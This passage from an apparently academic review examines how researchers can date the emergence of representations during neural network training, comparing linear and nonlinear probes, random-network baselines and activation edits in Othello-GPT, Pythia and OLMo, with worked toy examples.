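Passing the floor with a nonlinear probe does not show that the network computed the flips. The features for each square mostly describe that square's history. If the activations also encode when the players used the neighbouring squares, an MLP could work out some of the flips from that information. Garg notes that including rough guesses about flips would raise the floor.

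If researchers test every checkpoint on the same games, the floor is the same throughout training and appears as a horizontal line on the plot. In the invented example with seven checkpoints, the nonlinear probe starts at 74%, below the 80% floor. It recovers 20% of the headroom by step 5,000 and 55% by step 10,000. The linear probe is still just below the floor at step 20,000.

The 90% threshold in that example corresponds to half the headroom, so neither onset could come from placement alone. Both probes have the same floor, so the 70,000-step gap between their onsets remains. A floor can therefore show that a threshold is too low, but it can't explain why one probe crosses a sensible threshold before the other.

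Floors and ceilings do move when the inputs change between checkpoints, as they did when Jin and Rinard's model wrote its own programs. Raw scores can then mislead, as Garg shows with transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. The probes predicted the total precision of the studies, which depends partly on a hidden variable. On a different distribution of data, their score (R², the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data also revealed less about the hidden variable, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the representation got worse.

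### Onsets that follow the words

Simple cues can also set the date for a linear probe. Reblitz-Richardson used linear probes on four sets of sentence pairs and compared them with a classifier that sees only which words a sentence contains. The threshold for the onset was 70% in each case:

| How the two sentences in a pair differ | Accuracy from words alone | Onset (step) | Probe accuracy at onset | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
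|---|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 | 76% | 96% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 | 79% | 98% |
| Mild words whose moral meaning depends on context | 63% | 5,000 | 71% | 77% |
| Grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 72% | 77% |

The higher the word-only score, the earlier the onset. With only four datasets, the two orders would match exactly by chance one time in 24. The order of the last two is also uncertain, because the onset for context-dependent meaning ranged from step 4,000 to step 7,000 across four ways of splitting the data. The problem is clearer in the first two rows, where the word-only score is above 70% and both probes were still below it at the onset, so crossing the threshold required no information beyond which words were present.

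The probe for morally loaded words scored only 59% at step 0, even though an untrained network's activations already differ from word to word. Early training may have made the words easier for a linear probe to tell apart. That would be a real change in the network, but a much smaller one than learning to represent whether an action is wrong.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a harder test for the context-dependent sentences. In one type, a person lies either to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother, so the motive decides whether the act is wrong. In another, the same gift goes to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the deciding words. The probe's accuracy started near chance, at about 55%. By step 2,000 it had passed the 60% that a word-only classifier reached on the same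 test, and it levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000.

This rise is better evidence that the network was learning something about moral meaning, because the words from the training sentences help little with the fourth type. The transfer score passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the ordinary onset at step 5,000, even though the transfer test is harder. The dates are hard to compare directly because the ordinary onset uses an average over all 16 layers, including weak ones, which may explain the difference.

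Garg found a similar contrast in fully trained language models. A classifier that used only the wording could tell true from false comparisons of numbers with 97 to 99% accuracy. After training on those comparisons, it did no better than chance on statements about Spanish–English translations, while published probes on the models' activations reached 97%.

### A small probe on a random network

The Othello results are good evidence against the simplest version of the artifact argument. If Li and colleagues' MLP probe could work out the board from any record of the moves, it should have done so on the untrained network, since random weights almost certainly preserve the moves. It did barely better there than a linear probe but made few mistakes on the trained network, so training must have changed the activations in a way the probe needed.

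Sutter and colleagues' largest map did succeed on a random network, but it was much more powerful than the Othello probe and had an easier task. It had 8 layers and a million training cases, and it had to handle only two possible name orders. The Othello probe had one hidden layer and had to compute the result of up to 59 moves of flipping discs. Whether a probe can compute the answer by itself thus depends on the probe and the task, and researchers can check by running the same probe at step 0.

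This check shows that Li and colleagues' probe does not compute the whole board from moves that the network has merely stored in some form, but the probe could still compute much of the board from moves stored in a convenient form.

A small probe has trouble recovering the moves from the random network's activations. The MLP's best accuracy on them was 74.6%, while Garg's classifiers reached 80% given only who had placed each disc and when. The studies used different samples of games, but the comparison suggests that the MLP could not reliably recover even the placements. Its score therefore doesn't show how accurate it would be if the activations encoded the placements clearly. Early in training, a network might encode them that way, with a separate direction for each square and player, before it computes any flips. The MLP's accuracy could then rise well above its score at step 0 without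 the network representing the board.

A closer control would train the same MLP on a clean encoding of the game, showing who played on each square and at which move, instead of on the network's activations. The number of training examples would stay the same. If the MLP reached 90% accuracy on this encoding, reaching 90% on the activations would not show that the network had computed any flips. If it stayed near 80%, the artifact explanation would be much less plausible.

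Subtracting the score at step 0 from later scores can't replace this control, because the part of the score that comes from the map or probe itself can evidently fall during training as well as rise. Sutter and colleagues' 4-layer map did well on the untrained Pythia-410M and then worse at step 1,000, perhaps because the model made little use of context then. In their smallest models, which never learned the task, nonlinear maps were perfect before training and less accurate after it.

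### When the network and the probe share the work

On the fully trained Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe for black and white probably does some of the computation itself, by converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. Its high accuracy is still good evidence that the network keeps track of flips, because this conversion is such a small part of the computation.

The same thing could happen with mine and yours labels earlier in training. Let p be +1 if the player to move placed the disc and −1 if the opponent did. Let f be +1 if the disc has flipped an even number of times and −1 if it has flipped an odd number of times. The disc now belongs to the player to move if p and f agree, so its owner is

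m = pf.

Suppose that at some checkpoint the activations contain p and f as separate signals but not m. A linear probe for mine and yours would fail, for the same reason it fails on black and white in the finished network. An MLP probe with four hidden units per square could succeed. The network would still have done most of the computation, because finding f requires following all the flips.

Now suppose that the activations contain p and the times at which the players used the nearby squares, but not f. A larger MLP probe might learn to estimate f from those times, in which case the probe would do most of the computation. Nonlinear probes could still be equally accurate on the two networks, and could beat the random-network baseline by a wide margin on both.

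Training MLP probes of several sizes at each checkpoint would help tell these cases apart. A probe should need only a few hidden units per square if the network has already computed f, but many more if the probe has to estimate f from the moves. The difference may not be sharp, since Li and colleagues' probes improved with width even on the fully trained network, where the probe seems to need only a single multiplication.

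## Can a representation exist first and become linear later?

A representation can, in principle, exist first and become linear later. A network can hold a variable in a form that cannot be recovered by a weighted sum of activations, such as a product of two signals, and training can later give the variable its own direction. Several features of training favour representing variables as directions. But no published study appears to have followed one variable through both stages, and a network that computes the variable late in training can produce the same probe curves as one that computes it early and makes it linear late.

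Researchers sometimes infer a representation's format from probes alone. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats a large gap in performance between linear and nonlinear probes as a sign of a nonlinear representation. That inference is safe only if the nonlinear probe isn't computing the feature itself from other information in the activations.

### Why training might favour directions

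Each transformer layer applies matrices to the activations. A hidden unit in an MLP layer, for example, takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. If a variable y has its own direction, any unit can read it in one step by aligning its weights with that direction. If the activations hold only p and q, where y = pq, the network has to multiply them before a unit can read y this way.

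The multiplication takes four ReLU units, as in the conversion from "mine" and "yours" to "black" and "white". If twenty later components use y and each does its own multiplication, they need 80 units in total. If an earlier layer multiplies once and writes the result as a direction, four are enough. Training does not directly penalize using more units, but the 76 units saved can help with other predictions. On this account, a variable that many components use should become linear sooner than one that a single component uses, which might never become linear.

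The output layer is stricter because it computes each token's score as a weighted sum, so whatever decides the next token must be represented linearly by that point. In Othello, that is the legality of each move, not the colour of each disc, so the output layer does not directly require the board state to be linear.

A model can write a variable along a direction without a linear probe being able to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes features that a layer represents linearly from features that are also linearly accessible, and finds that the number of features a layer can hold depends on which of the two is required. When many features share a small space, their directions overlap and interfere. A linear probe might therefore succeed only once training has reduced the interference, even if the direction existed earlier.

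Some variables stay nonlinear to the end. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including recurrent networks that encode a token's position in concentric layers, and language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. (A linear probe with one score per day can still read a circle, because a straight line can cut off any one of its seven points.)

### How gradient descent lines up directions

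*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how such directions form. It models text with binary concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female. The next word, "king" or "queen", determines both. The model has a vector for each context and each word, and a word's probability grows with the exponential of the dot product of its vector and the context's. The paper calls a concept linear if changing it always moves the vector in the same direction, so that king − queen is parallel to man − woman.

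Take two words that differ only in gender, and let v be the male word's vector minus the female word's. Let w₁ be a context that requires a male word and w₀ one that requires a female word. The model must make the wrong word very unlikely in both contexts, which amounts to minimizing

exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v).

Every pair of words shares the same context vectors, w₁ and w₀, so gradient descent pushes the difference v between each pair's word vectors in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues proved that if the context vectors stay fixed, the cosine similarity between any two of these differences approaches 1. If the context vectors are also trained, and training begins from suitable starting points, w₁ − w₀ aligns with the same direction.

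A small example shows how this could turn a nonlinear code into a linear one. Let w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0, 0), and give four words these vectors:

| Word | Gender direction | Gender × royalty | Royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | s/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| Queen | −s/2 | −1/2 | +1 |
| Man | s/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Woman | −s/2 | +1/2 | −1 |

At the start, s = 0. A nonlinear probe can find the gender by multiplying the last two numbers, but a linear probe cannot find it at all. The two differences are (s, 1, 0) and (s, −1, 0). The gradient has no second component, so the 1 and −1 never change, while s grows. If the differences follow the gradient in continuous time t, then s = ln(1 + 2t), and their cosine similarity is

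(s² − 1) / (s² + 1).

The cosine similarity between the two differences passes 0 at t = 0.9 and 0.8 at t = 9.5, but reaches 0.98 only at about t = 10,500. Without noise, a linear probe can read the gender as soon as s is above zero, when the two differences still point in nearly opposite directions. Dating linearity by when the directions become parallel can therefore give a far later date than a linear probe would.

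In simulations with three to seven concepts, Jiang and colleagues found average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 0.997, which rose rapidly as the loss fell. In the language model LLaMA-2, matching directions for contexts and words were more similar than non-matching ones, but much less similar than in the simulations.

The theory does not extend easily to an Othello board. The proof covers one simplified part of next-token prediction, and Lee and colleagues note that such guarantees apply only to the last layer before the output matrix. The theory's model is also built on the assumption that the next token reveals the value of every concept, but a single Othello move gives little information about most of the board. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes a more general explanation, based on architectural constraints, for why linear readouts work in deep nonlinear models.

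Alignment can also decrease. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the training dynamics of a simple network with two concepts, such as shape and colour. They split the effect of shape on the activations into a part of strength λ_S that is the same for both colours, and a part of strength λ_SC that reverses with colour. The alignment of the shape direction across the two colours is

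α = (λ_S − λ_SC) / (λ_S + λ_SC),

which matches the word example with λ_S = s² and λ_SC = 1. If training starts from very small weights, α can rise close to 1, stay there for a long time and then fall to a lower final value set by the inputs and targets. Yang and colleagues also saw a rise and fall in a convolutional network trained on images of 3D shapes.

The exact solution is for a network without nonlinear functions. Such a network cannot multiply signals, so shape must already be linear in its inputs. The solution therefore describes how well a probe trained on red objects will work on blue ones, but not how a network converts a product code into a direction.

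### Linear structure and the frequency of facts

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for linear structure at eight checkpoints of two OLMo language models. For each of about two dozen relations, such as a country and its largest city, they approximated the model's computation with one linear map from the subject's activations to those that produce the answer, rather than training a probe. They then used the map to edit the subject's activations, for instance to make the model output that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Their *causality* score is the share of these edits that work.

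Causality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data so far. In OLMo-7B, causality averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times or more on average. For the smaller OLMo-1B, the threshold was about 4,000. The stage of training mattered little, because relations that were frequent enough already had good linear maps at the earliest checkpoint.

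The number of relevant examples a model has seen may therefore predict when a representation becomes linear better than the number of training steps does. If the same holds for world states, the representations of different parts of an Othello board could become linear at different times, depending on how often the games involve those parts, and an average over all 64 squares would hide the differences.

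The relation between a star and its constellation is the most suggestive evidence that a representation can exist first and become linear later. OLMo-7B gave the right answer 84% of the time after seeing a few examples in the prompt, but causality was only 44%. The pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model could evidently retrieve these facts without one linear map that worked for the whole relation. But the relation had not become linear by the end of training, so it shows at most that a representation can exist without being linear.

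Other relations had higher causality than accuracy. At one point, the relation between a country and its food had a causality of 65% and an accuracy of only 42%. A low causality score is also different from a failed linear probe, because the map has to work for editing the representation as well as reading it. Without nonlinear probes on the same checkpoints, Merullo and colleagues' results show when linear structure appears but not what form the facts took before then.

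### Linear across layers or across training

A variable can also go from nonlinear to linear within a single pass through a trained network. For example, an early layer can hold p and q, and a later layer can hold their product as a direction. This change happens across layers rather than during training, like the rise in board accuracy across the layers of a trained Othello network.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives a clear example in small transformers trained on sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random. The vectors for a fact's subject and attribute nearly cancel if the fact is true, but leave a longer remainder if it is false, and the direction of this remainder varies from fact to fact. The remainder's length therefore encodes whether the fact is true, and no weighted sum of the vector's components can compute that length.

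The network's next operation, normalization, divides each vector by its length. Suppose every vector also has a constant component of 1, at right angles to the rest of the vector, and the rest has length 0.5 for true facts and 2 for false ones. After normalization, the constant component becomes 1/√1.25 = 0.89 for true facts and 1/√5 = 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. In the trained network, linear probes applied before normalization did no better than always giving the most common answer, but they worked when applied after it.

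The same study may help explain why the linear probe began to work so late in training. In a simplified version of the network, the connections that recall a subject's attribute form before those that produce the cancellation. Until the later connections form, true and false facts produce vectors of the same length, so normalization has no difference in length to convert into a linear code. This suggests that the network computed truth late and made it linear almost at once, rather than holding it in a nonlinear form for thousands of batches.

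In Yang and colleagues' solution, alignment also depends on depth. For a network with six hidden layers, an input alignment of 0 and a target alignment of 0.6, their assumptions give an alignment of 0.10 in layer 1, 0.29 in layer 3 and 0.53 in layer 6 at the end of training.

Probing one fixed layer throughout training can confuse a representation becoming linear with a linear representation moving to an earlier layer. Suppose that at step 10,000 a network holds p and q in layer 3 and writes their product as a direction in layer 5. By step 50,000, it has learned to do the multiplication earlier, and the direction is already present in layer 3. A researcher who probes only layer 3 will see a nonlinear code become linear, even though layer 5 already had a linear representation at step 10,000. Running both linear and nonlinear probes at every layer and checkpoint would reveal this.

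### Two histories with the same probe curves

A harder problem remains even with a full set of probes. Two histories are possible for a label y that is +1 or −1 equally often.

In a toy example of late computation, the activations encode two independent facts about the input from step 0, u₁ and u₂, each +1 or −1, and y is their product. The network starts computing y at step 5,000 and writes it along a new direction, with a strength s that grows by 0.01 every 1,000 steps.

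In the late linearization case, neither probe can find y at step 0. By step 5,000, the network has computed y and stores it as r and ry, where r is an independent variable. Othello-GPT similarly stores a disc's colour through the player to move and the disc's owner. From step 5,000, the network adds a direction for y, with the same growing strength s.

From step 5,000 onwards, the activations are (u₁, u₂, sy) in the late-computation history and (r, ry, sy) in the late-linearization history. In both, the first two numbers multiply to y, because r × ry = r²y = y, and all four combinations of their signs are equally common. The activations therefore have the same distribution in both histories, so no probe for y, of any size, can do better on one than on the other.

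If we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each number, a linear probe can't use the first two, because reversing both their signs leaves y unchanged. It has to use the third, so its accuracy is Φ(2s). A nonlinear probe can multiply the signs of the first two. Each sign is right 97.7% of the time, so the product is right about 96% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²).

| Step | Nonlinear probe, late computation | Nonlinear probe, late linearization | Linear probe, both histories |
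|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 96% | 50% |
| 25,000 | at least 96% | at least 96% | 66% |
| 69,000 | at least 96% | at least 96% | 90% |
| 105,000 | at least 96% | at least 96% | 98% |

At a 90% threshold, the linear onset is near step 69,000 in both networks, but only the late-linearization network computed y before it began to write the direction. Sutter and colleagues find that simpler maps succeed only later in training, which is also compatible with either history.

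### How to tell the histories apart

In this example, the random-network baseline distinguishes the two histories, because the nonlinear probe scores 96% at step 0 in one and 50% in the other. But it fails if u₁ and u₂ become clean signals only during early training, as the record of who placed each disc does in Othello. If they become clean by step 5,000, the nonlinear probe starts at 50% in both histories, and the curves match throughout.

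Probes for other labels can help show whether the network has computed y or only stored the facts that determine it. Let u₃ be another fact about the input, and suppose the network has no reason to compute u₁u₃. If the activations hold the facts separately, a nonlinear probe should learn u₁u₃ about as easily as u₁u₂. If the network has computed y and kept only r and ry, the probe for u₁u₃ should fail. Jin and Rinard's test with altered program meanings uses the same logic. The test is inconclusive if the network keeps both the result and the original facts, because the probe then succeeds on both labels.

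A linear probe for ry is more direct evidence, though it is hard to know which r to try. If the probe predicts ry better than simple features of the input can, the network must have done some of the computation. The mine and yours labels served as ry for the finished Othello-GPT, and running the same probe on earlier checkpoints would help date the computation.

Researchers can also edit the stored code. If later layers use y as encoded by r and ry, reversing the sign of ry alone should change the output as if y had changed. Reversing both signs should leave y, and any output that depends only on y, unchanged. In the late-computation history, the network has not yet multiplied u₁ and u₂ at step 5,000, so the edits should not produce this pattern.

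A successful edit would show that the network uses the product of the two numbers by that checkpoint, but not that earlier layers had computed y, since later layers might be multiplying two raw facts about the input. A failed edit would not rule out a representation of y, because a network can store y without using it. Once the direction for y has appeared, the edit must also reverse sy, or the activations will contain a combination that never occurs naturally.

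Strong evidence for linearization would combine these tests. At an early checkpoint, linear probes for y would fail at every layer, a linear probe for ry would score above the input floor, and edits to r and ry would change the output correctly. At a later checkpoint, a linear probe for y would succeed.

### In-context bindings in Pythia

Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of Pythia models provides some of this evidence. It tracks how accurately a linear probe identifies the task that the prompt assigned to a name. In a second implementation of the experiment, on Pythia-1.4B, the probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over the model's training, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. Each prompt contained six tasks, so guessing among them would be right 17% of the time.

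The information became much easier for a linear probe to read, which could have happened in three ways. The model may have become better at bringing the right task forward from earlier in the prompt to the end of the question, where the probe reads the activations. The task may already have been present there in a nonlinear form that training made linear. Or it may always have been encoded along a direction, with a signal that grew stronger relative to the noise.

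Ravulapalli and Chadha used only linear probes, so their study can't show linearization. A nonlinear probe on the same checkpoints could narrow down the explanations. If its performance rose together with the linear probe's, a change of format would be an unlikely explanation. If it performed well from the start, the representation might have become linear later, or the nonlinear probe might have learned to match names to tasks by itself.

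Another experiment tested whether adding a direction that pointed from the wrong task towards the right one would correct the model's errors. At step 1,000, this fixed 9 of 324 errors in Pythia-1.4B. At step 8,000, it fixed 239 of 298, close to the rate at the end of training (241 of 271). When the probe was used to choose the target task, the edit fixed only 56 errors at step 8,000 but 174 at the end.

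By step 8,000, then, the later layers could already respond to a linear signal for the task, although the probe often couldn't identify the right task. The network may have learned to use the direction before it learned to encode the right task along it, which would be closer to late computation than to late linearization. However, the edited layer differed between checkpoints, and pushing the activations towards a task may simply have raised the score of the word that names it.

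The study also shows that a representation's format can change without becoming more linear. During later training on coding problems, the score of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 86% to 71%, while the scores of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. Part of the original probe's drop must therefore come from a mismatch with the new activations rather than a loss of linearly readable information.

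### Linear probes on random features

So far, we have taken a linear probe's success as the sign that a representation has become linear. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that this test is too lenient, because a linear probe can read almost any smooth function of the input from random features if the layer is wide enough.

The product y = u₁u₂ shows why. Take a hidden unit with random weights a and b that computes ReLU(au₁ + bu₂). Its correlation with y, averaged over the four combinations of signs, is

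(|a + b| − |a − b|) / 4,

which is not zero unless a or b is. Almost every random unit therefore contains some of the product. Without noise, four such units are generally enough for a linear probe to recover y exactly. The combination of random layer and linear probe is itself a nonlinear probe of u₁ and u₂, with the network supplying the hidden layer.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this with two hidden variables, which they turned into 256 random waves and passed through a small ReLU network. A linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 hidden units. They propose three further measurements to distinguish this from a representation that the variables dominate:

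- *Reverse predictivity* measures how much of the variance in the activations a linear function of the variables can predict. With 1,024 hidden units, it was about 20% in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with weight decay.
- *Spectral concentration* measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the variables. In the trained network, the top two directions held 99.6% of the variance, compared with about 25% in the untrained one.
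- *Out-of-distribution generalization* measures whether a probe trained under one set of conditions works under another. The untrained network did badly at small and moderate widths but nearly caught up at large ones.

The simulation suggests another mechanism for linearization. Without weight decay, which penalizes large weights, the linear probe was just as accurate, but the trained network's reverse predictivity was only 78%. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that reading a variable from a weak direction takes large output weights, so penalizing those weights pushes the network to put the variable along a stronger direction.

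Real models fall between the two extremes. In DINOv3, an image model, a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Reverse predictivity was only 18%, though still higher than the 2% in an untrained copy. When a probe trained on one drawing style was tested on another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

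Dating a linear onset therefore also requires a random-network baseline. In Othello, a linear probe is probably unlikely to succeed on an untrained network, since even Li and colleagues' MLP read the board poorly there. The theorem guarantees success only when the network is wide enough, and the board state after many flips is a much harder function than two smooth variables.

Low reverse predictivity does not rule out linearization either. At step 105,000 in the two-history example, a linear probe reads y with 98% accuracy, but reverse predictivity is 27% because y accounts for 1 of the 3.75 units of variance in the activations. The other two signals and the noise make up the rest. Kutluozen and colleagues compare the score with a ceiling, the largest share of the variance that any single variable could have. Here each of the three directions has a third of the variance, so the ceiling is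 33%, and the score for y is 80% of that.

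## Which onset should count?

Which onset should count depends on the claim. For the claim that a network represents the board, the best single date is the first checkpoint at which editing the activations through a simple probe changes the network's moves as the rules require. This date may be late, because a network can represent the board before using it to choose moves. The nonlinear probe's onset shows only that a probe can recover the board from the activations, perhaps by doing much of the computation itself.

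### Four events

"The network now represents the board" can describe four different events, each with its own test:

| Event | Test at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| The board is recoverable | A nonlinear probe of a stated size passes a threshold |
| The board is linearly readable | A linear probe passes the same threshold |
| The network uses the board | Editing the board in the activations changes the predicted moves correctly |
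| Behaviour depends on the board | Removing the board from the activations makes the predicted moves worse |

With ideal probes, the board cannot become linearly readable before it becomes recoverable, but the network's use of the board has no fixed order relative to these two onsets. A network's layers contain nonlinear functions, so it could use a board that no linear probe can read. It could also leave a linearly readable board unused, as Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer network may have done.

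A network can use its board representation without depending on it, because it can have several ways to find a legal move. Editing the representation might change the network's predictions even if the network could do nearly as well without it.

An average can also obscure how much a network depends on a representation. *MetaOthello* describes a network trained on both standard Othello and a variant called NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. A small circuit in this network identifies which game is being played. Disabling it lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The circuit matters mostly in the rare positions where the two games have different legal moves.

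### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe because every probe underestimates the information in the activations. If T is the label and A the activations, a probe's average loss is

loss = H(T | A) + D,

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Suppose a disc's colour carries 1 bit of uncertainty, and a linear probe's loss is 0.9 bits while an MLP's is 0.2. The linear probe shows that the activations hold at least 0.1 bits about the colour, and the MLP shows that they hold at least 0.8.

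Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the representation or has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe shows that the information is there by learning to predict the label from the activations. They also object to choosing probes that do poorly on random word tags. The best probe for such tags is a lookup table, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language.

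The strongest probe is the right choice for testing whether an outside observer could recover the board. It can't date the network's own work, because an unrestricted probe succeeds at step 0. Pimentel and colleagues' baseline comparison doesn't solve this. They measure a *gain*, which is the information in the activations minus what remains after a function reduces them to, for example, the identity of the current word. For Othello, the function might keep only the last move. With ideal probes, the gain would then be what the full list of moves reveals about the board beyond the last move. This amount is a property of Othello, so it stays the same throughout training.

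### The case for a simple probe

Alain and Bengio illustrate the opposite view by showing a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of its file. The bytes contain more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape. They conclude that neural networks produce representations that are useful for computation, and that information content is the wrong way to measure them.

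A linear probe suits this view because a later layer could just as easily read whatever the probe reads. The probe also learns less of the task on its own, which is why it was more selective than an MLP in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

However, untrained layers can help a linear probe, as they did in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes throughout an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits. The probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

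### Edits to the Othello board

The case for interventions is that a probe only finds a correlation. Even information that a probe can read easily has no effect on what the network does if the network never uses it.

Li and colleagues tested use by changing the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a different board. They kept the probe's weights fixed and repeatedly updated the activations x by gradient descent:

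x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

Here p is the probe, B′ is the board with one disc changed, L is the cross-entropy loss and α is the step size. They edited the activations at the latest move, starting at layer 4. After each edit they ran the next layer and edited again, because that layer partly restored the original disc.

Nanda and colleagues instead used a single addition at each layer. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" direction for that square.

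Both groups used benchmarks of 1,000 cases. If the edited board has N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues report these average errors per case:

| Edit | No edit | Through the nonlinear probe | Along a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
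| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues give the same average error of 0.12 for changing a disc, against a slightly different no-edit figure of 2.68. The predicted and correct lists both contain N moves, so every illegal move included means a legal one left out, and any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at most 6% of cases had an error.

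Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 boards into positions that legal play can never reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized which moves are legal in these positions, because no game in its training data leads to them.

Both probes therefore found something that the finished network uses, but this does not mean that the network stores discs as black and white. In any given position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc from white to black is the same edit as changing it between "mine" and "yours". Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe may have changed much the same signal as Nanda and colleagues' addition. The difference between 0.12 and 0.10 is also no reason to prefer one probe, because the methods edited different layers in different ways.

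An edit can also work partially, so dating when a model starts to use a representation requires a threshold, just as dating a probe's onset does. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify which discs the last move had flipped. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs, errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a reduction of 71%. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction removed 96% of the errors in the main test.

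Failed edits are harder to interpret than successful ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may undo the edit. At an early checkpoint, an edit could fail because it is too weak or covers the wrong layers, even if the network already uses its board representation.

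### Legal moves before the full board

Even the finished network does not always compute the whole board before it predicts the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones. To get the top moves at each layer, they applied the network's output matrix to that layer's activations. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

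Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict. If a probe is 99.6% accurate on each square and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴). Nanda and colleagues therefore tried looser criteria, requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal, and found the same pattern.

Late in the game, few squares are empty and a growing share of them are legal moves. The network may use shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square is next to certain discs. But its representation of the board still affects its predictions. In 1,000 positions after move 30, editing that representation reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a quick guess that later layers refine using the board.

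These results concern the order of layers in a finished network, not the order of learning, but they suggest that legal-move accuracy could rise during training before the network represents the full board, especially for late positions. A study should therefore report legal-move accuracy separately for early and late moves.

### Edits through very flexible maps

Interventions don't settle which onset should count if the edit can compute the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues' 8-layer map did this on an untrained language model, after they trained the map to produce the answers they were testing for. The map's success shows only that the output depends on the activations, which is true of any working network.

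The Othello edits are better evidence because the researchers trained their probes only to read the board, not to change the moves. The effect on the moves was therefore an independent test.

An edit made through a large nonlinear probe could still give a misleading result. Suppose a network stores only a record of moves and uses shortcuts to choose its next move from that record. The probe might work out the board from the record, and an edit through the probe might then change the record. The network's predictions could follow the edit even though the network had never computed the board. Testing edits to unreachable positions makes this error less likely, because no legal record produces those boards, but researchers would need to run the test at each checkpoint.

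### Readable before the model can report it

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a linear probe with a model's own answers across the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. To create a hidden state to detect, they gave the model nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to its activations on every token of one sentence, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. The probe predicted the altered sentence from the activations at the last token.

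In the 32-billion-parameter model, with a vector four times as long as a typical activation, they found:

| Checkpoint | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The linear probe reaches the 80% threshold by 8.4 billion tokens, before the model's answers do. The untrained network was also well above chance. In a separate test on three random networks, with a different edit and no question in the prompt, a linear probe still identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time from a position 256 tokens after the list.

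The delay has causes besides the model learning to use the information. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model received none and may not understand the question at this early stage. The result also depends on which layer the researchers alter. In the released model, accuracy was 89.6% when they altered the output of the first layer (layer 0), but 37.7% when they altered layer 6, so with the layer 6 change the model's answers would never reach the 80% threshold. Rubin and colleagues also caution that their comparison does not show that the model answers using the features the probe reads.

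### Slow representations and biased outputs

A network's behaviour can also improve suddenly after its representation has been improving for some time. In *grokking*, a network gets nearly all its training examples right while its accuracy on new examples stays near chance, and only much later does it generalize. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated two parts of this process by writing the network as

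f(x) = Wφ(x),

where φ(x) is the final activation vector and W is the output matrix. They trained networks on modular addition, on combining permutations and on finding the parity of three hidden inputs.

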